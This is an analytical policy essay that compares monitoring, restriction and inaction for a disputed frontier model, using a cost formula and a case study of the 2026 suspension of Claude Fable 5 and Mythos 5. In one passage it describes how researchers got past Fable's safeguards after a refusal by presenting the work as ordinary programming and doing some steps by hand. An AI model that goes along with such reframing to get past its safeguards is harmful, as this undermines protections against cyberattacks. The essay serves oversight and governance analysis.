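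The case for accelerated approval also depends on who bears the risk. The patients who take an unproven drug are seriously ill, often have no good alternative, and stand to gain if it works. Larch's customers would gain from early access, but if Larch turned out to be above the threshold, most of the harm would fall on victims of attacks that used it, who never agreed to take that risk. This makes it much harder to justify selling a model before finishing the tests when the disputed ability is a critical one.

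## Comparison with immediate restriction and no action

The risk to people who never agreed to it is a reason to take Larch off the market on 1 March and settle the dispute about its capabilities afterwards. The maker can answer that nobody has shown Larch to be dangerous, and that the rules for every other model should be enough. A monitoring period is a compromise between immediate restriction and no action, but it could be worse than either, depending on how much harm each option would do.

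### The cost per month

The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that Larch is above the threshold;
- *L*, the expected loss per month if Larch is above and nobody does anything about it;
- *m*, the share of that loss that monitoring and interim conditions prevent;
- *M*, the monthly cost of monitoring, including the harmless use that the interim conditions block;
- *R*, the monthly cost of restriction, which is mostly lost use and lost sales.

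No action costs *pL* a month on average. Restriction costs *R*, assuming it prevents the whole loss. Monitoring costs *M* + *p*(1 − *m*)*L*, because the conditions prevent only a fraction *m* of the loss. In an invented example, *p* is 0.2, *m* is 0.5, *R* is $15 million and *M* is $2 million.

| *L* | No action | Monitoring | Restriction | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | No action |
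| 50 | 10 | 7 | 15 | Monitoring |
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 15 | Monitoring |
| 200 | 40 | 22 | 15 | Restriction |

Monitoring has a lower expected loss than no action when *L* is above *M*/(*pm*), which is 20, and a lower expected loss than restriction when *L* is below (*R* − *M*)/(*p*(1 − *m*)), which is 130. Without monitoring, the best choice would switch from no action to restriction at *L* = 75, where both have an expected loss of 15. Monitoring has an expected loss of 9.5 at that point, which is its largest improvement over the better of the other two options.

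Monitoring is the cheapest option for some range of losses only if *M* is less than *mR*. That condition doesn't depend on the probability *p*, so the maker and the institute can disagree about *p* and still agree that monitoring is the right choice for some size of loss, though they may not agree on the size. At a loss of 100, a maker who puts *p* at 5% would choose monitoring, and an institute that puts it at 30% would choose restriction.

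The hardest quantity to estimate is *L*. Suppose that a Larch above the threshold had a one in 1,000 chance each month of causing an attack that cost $100 billion. Then *L* would be 100, and monitoring would be cheapest. If the chance were one in 500, *L* would be 200, and restriction would be cheapest. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell which of these is right. The calculation still shows which facts matter, and it gives a clear answer in some cases where *L* hardly matters.

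### Published weights and the value of waiting

One such case is a model whose weights are public. If the maker publishes Larch's weights, *m* falls to zero, because anyone can remove the safeguards and run a copy that no detector covers. Monitoring then costs *M* + *pL*, always more than the *pL* of doing nothing, so it is never the cheapest choice. A small amount of remaining control wouldn't change this. With the figures above, monitoring isn't the cheapest choice at any value of *L* unless it prevents more than 13% of the loss.

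Restriction doesn't work after a model's weights are published either. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models total about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

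Somebody therefore has to decide before publication. The maker can delay publishing the weights and still offer Larch to customers from its own servers, and economists have a way to value that delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land. An owner can preserve the land this year and develop it next year, but can't restore it once it has been developed. If the owner expects to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

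Suppose *L* is 50 and another company will publish an equally capable model in six months. After that, withholding Larch will protect nobody. In three months, tests will show whether Larch is above or below the threshold.

| Choice | Expected cost over six months |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.2 × 50 × 6 = 60 |
| Withhold Larch for six months | 15 × 6 = 90 |
| Withhold it for three months, then publish if it is below | 15 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 × 3 = 54 |
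| Offer it under monitoring for three months, then publish if it is below | 7 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 × 3 = 30 |

Someone who compared only the first two choices would publish now. But waiting for the test results is cheaper than either, and it is cheaper still if customers can use Larch on the maker's servers in the meantime. (The last row ignores the cost to customers who need the weights themselves.)

Learning also widens the range of *L* in which monitoring is worthwhile for a model whose weights stay private. On the same timetable, monitoring is better than no action when *L* is above 12, and better than a restriction that stops all testing when *L* is below 250. Without learning, those limits are 20 and 130. If the institute can keep testing during the restriction, however, it gets the same answer under either policy, and the upper limit returns to 130. Learning is therefore a reason to keep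 testing Larch, but it is a reason to keep selling Larch only if customers' use produces evidence that the tests can't.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this extra value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole, so 90 days without testing add very little. Some of Hanemann's conclusions need changing when the choice isn't all-or-nothing, as when a maker offers a model to only some customers.

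### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of immediate restriction is the US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

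Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also spoke to US officials. Citing an account in *Politico*, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and met resistance.

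At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Businesses that had built the models into their own software risked losing service even if all their staff were American.

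The government cited national security. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, and the Amazon report convinced them that this was about to happen. Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability.

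Anthropic later tested this claim more fully. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable had found, as described in Amazon's report. Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the report at the time. In her account, the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Fable refused their first request, so they presented the work as ordinary programming and completed several steps by hand. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her conclusion that this "should never have triggered an export control".

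The government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

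The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Alex Stamos, in comments reprinted in thezvi's *Fable #6*, thought that American models would become much less useful for defensive security work outside a trusted group. He expected companies that sell security services to turn to Chinese models, because they could not build products on a model available only to that group. He made this prediction within hours of the announcement, but the harm to defenders is real, since they spend much of their time finding and fixing flaws.

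Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with the testing;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a chance to test the new safeguards built in response;
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all developers.

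The second commitment is a form of enhanced reporting that has no end date and applies whether or not anyone disputes a model's capabilities.

### What a monitoring period would have changed

Both sides in the dispute over Fable accepted that the underlying model was very capable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The two sides disagreed about how much of that ability the public could reach through Fable, which is not quite the kind of dispute a monitoring period is meant for. But this was still a question of fact, and testers could begin to answer it by giving the same tasks to weaker models.

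Suppose Anthropic and the government had already agreed to terms like Larch's, with a 14-day monitoring period. On 12 June both sides would have received the Amazon report in writing. Anthropic would have sent doubtful security requests to Opus 4.8 while it built a better filter, much as it did later. It was already keeping Fable's customer data for 30 days, so it could have searched all the data since the release for other people using the technique. The testing centre would have repeated the comparison with weaker models, probably within days, and published its conclusion by 26 June. Customers would have kept most of Fable throughout. The Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had already selected, might not have lost Mythos at all.

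Comparing the harms of each option also favours a monitoring period. *L* should include only the harm that a model adds to what attackers can do with other models. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and its first criterion is how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow. By that measure, *L* for the Amazon technique was close to zero, and doing nothing would have caused the least harm. Officials may have been right that worse jailbreaks were coming, in which case *L* could have been large. But Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company had shown that it could switch the model off the same day, so the government could have waited a week and still restricted Fable.

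Geomblog's *The "fable" of Anthropic and the USG* (2026) took a similar view at the time, suggesting that independent testers could examine powerful models before and after release, report the risks to the companies, and check that the companies addressed them. According to the post, this approach would be imperfect and would depend on companies' willingness to cooperate.

The best argument for the order is that Anthropic had just resisted a request. Within three weeks of receiving the order, the company had a new classifier and had made four commitments. Some of this might have happened anyway, since Anthropic says it had been working with the government on early testing for months. A monitoring period that ended in automatic restriction would also have put pressure on Anthropic, without cutting off every customer first. Nobody has tried this approach, so it isn't clear it would have worked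 as quickly.

Most of the published evidence also comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. This includes the results for weaker models, the 99% figure and even the testing centre's favourable opinion. Moussouris supports the company on the Amazon report, but she could speak only about what she had read. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that when the controls ended, it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially on access by foreign nationals. Officials may have known something worse that they never published. A monitoring period with written findings would have given outsiders much more evidence.

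### The case for restricting at once

One argument for immediate restriction is that attacks can be fast. Astra broke into a hardened browser in 29 hours, and OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face's production systems within three days. If Larch is above the threshold, somebody could use it to complete an attack before the first fortnightly report is due, so the interim conditions have to provide the protection in the meantime. If the maker has no working safeguards on 1 March, *m* is close to zero and the case for restricting Larch is strong, but only until the safeguards work. The monitoring period can then begin.

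The harm may also be permanent. The cost comparison counts a one in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million, but many people would pay more to avoid the first, and more still if it involved deaths. For people with this preference, restriction becomes the better choice well before *L* reaches 130.

But restriction can cause permanent harm too. Camille Stewart Gloster, who heads a cybersecurity advisory firm and whom thezvi also quotes, says companies were using Mythos to find flaws and test defences when the order stopped them. If an attacker exploited one of those flaws before access returned, the damage would have outlasted the order. The risk of permanent harm is a stronger argument for restriction in biology, where restriction hinders fewer harmless users.

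Another premise is that misuse is hard to detect, so a government that waits for proof may not act until after a disaster. This is a good argument against relying on months without incidents as evidence of safety. It does not favour restriction over a monitoring period built around tests, since both can include the same tests. If a restriction stops people from testing the model, as an order that locks out a developer's foreign staff might, the dispute will take longer to settle.

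Barnett makes the broader argument that governments may lose the power to restrain AI at all. AI chips may spread to places no one is tracking. Better methods may let people train dangerous models on small clusters of computers. Businesses and the public may come to depend on AI, and AI companies may gain enough influence to block restrictions. Once a dangerous model exists, the problem is also lasting, because no developer can prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals, because nobody knows where the points of no return are.

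Barnett recommends measures that would keep restriction possible without restricting every disputed model: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, making developers report their models' capabilities, and negotiating with other countries, especially China. In Barnett's view, the burden now would be relatively small. The equivalent for Larch is to keep the weights secret and well guarded, record who holds copies, and have a legal order ready. The maker should also stop taking on new customers during the period, because every hospital that starts to rely on Larch in April makes the model harder to withdraw on 30 May.

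Barnett's argument is hardest to answer when the disputed ability is AI research. The danger then comes from what the model helps its maker build, and vetting customers does not reduce it. If the maker spends 90 days using Larch to improve its successor, the institute may decide correctly about Larch and still face a more dangerous model that nobody can verifiably delete. The interim conditions in such a dispute should therefore stop the maker from using the model for AI research, even if customers can still use it for everything else.

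If the lack of clear warning signs justifies restricting disputed models, it also justifies restricting all frontier models, which most supporters of restriction don't want. No one, including Larch's maker and the institute, can see a point of no return, whether for Larch or for undisputed models. Some people do want to restrict all frontier models, and a monitoring period for a few won't satisfy them.

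### The case for leaving the model alone

Most alarms may be false, and opponents of any special measure can cite Fable as evidence. In the worked example, four alarms in five are false, and monitoring is still the best option for a wide range of losses. If 49 in 50 were false, that range would move up to between 200 and 1,300. A high rate of false alarms therefore justifies doing nothing when the possible loss is small, but when the loss is large it does so only if alarms are almost never right. The alarm about Fable was false and OpenAI's alarm about Astra in August 2026 turned out to be right, but two cases can't establish a rate.

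Another argument is that ordinary rules and commercial pressure are enough. David Sacks made it in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still advises the president on science and technology. He wrote that a developer faces "massive product-liability exposure" if its product enables a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission if they think their unreleased models are too dangerous.

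Developers can slow down voluntarily, as OpenAI did with Astra. But Larch's maker believes that Larch is below the threshold, so it has no reason to. Liability gives it some reason to be careful, but victims would first have to trace an attack to Larch, and the maker can't pay more than it has. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, could compensate far more people than a start-up could. Ordinary reporting would help even less, because most of the laws require a report only after an incident.

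Sacks also expects approval to become a bottleneck. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls the proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers wait in line for licences, and predicts that models will queue for tests while China moves ahead. In his view, aviation and drug regulators take years to approve a product, and AI approval would be similarly slow.

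So far the restrictions have been much shorter than that. The order against Fable lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. But the stricter classifier and Anthropic's four commitments remained after the order ended, so not everything went back to how it was on 11 June. Opponents of temporary measures could fairly cite this as what they fear. The terms for Larch should therefore give each interim condition its own end date. Otherwise the maker could get a favourable decision on 30 May and still be running an over-cautious filter in December because everyone forgot to remove it.

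The formula most clearly supports the objection about cost. After Amodei called for mandatory audits and risk assessments in November, Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small companies could not, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. He called the plan regulatory capture, meaning the largest companies would benefit from rules written to control them.

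Whatever the size of the loss, monitoring can be the best option only if *M* is less than *mR*. Suppose that a small developer's model is worth 3 a month to its maker and customers, instead of Larch's 15. With *m* at 0.5, monitoring would have to cost less than 1.5, but it costs 2. No action would be cheapest when *L* is small, and restriction would be cheapest when *L* is large, so the small developer would never do best with a monitoring period, though a large developer could use one to stay in business during a dispute.

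This disadvantage is smaller if the institute has its tests and staff ready before a dispute begins, because the developer then doesn't have to pay to set them up from scratch. Small custom models also rarely come near a critical threshold. However, Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter. A monitoring period is no use for downloadable models.

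### Who may restrict a model

The US administration tried several approaches in June 2026. Trump's executive order of 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department effectively shut down two models, and by the end of the month the government was approving customers for the GPT-5.6 preview. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced Fable's return, he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that Trump was still dismissing talk of risks to humanity in September as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

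Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that developers of frontier models now need the government's explicit approval in practice, whatever the executive order says. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the "risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. Unpredictability makes planning harder for cautious developers too. Larch's maker can't prepare interim conditions if it doesn't know what might lead to an order or which customers the order would cover.

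On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic maintained this position in its response on 12 June, but said that such a power should come from a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, and that the order had met none of those standards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that by 30 November Amodei also wanted Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems.

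Sacks's position is less consistent than it first appears. He opposes requiring approval before release, yet he defended the order the day after it was issued, writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". An unexpected order can harm a developer more than a licensing rule because the developer can't plan for it. He could reply that an emergency order affects one model for a few weeks, while a licensing agency affects every model permanently. That difference helps his case only if emergency orders stay rare.

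Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In the House, a Democrat and a Republican have filed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order companies to limit, suspend or shut down AI products. A monitoring period also needs a legal power like this, because otherwise developers would comply with its interim conditions only voluntarily.

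The right to go to court is valuable, but an ordinary lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the controls on Fable lasted. A law could deal with this by allowing emergency orders but keeping them short. Thezvi, who thought the order against Fable was baseless, still believes the White House must be able to take such a model offline for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. An order could be limited to 14 days and then become a monitoring period, unless the government had given a court written technical grounds for keeping the model offline. For Fable, the deadline would have been 26 June.
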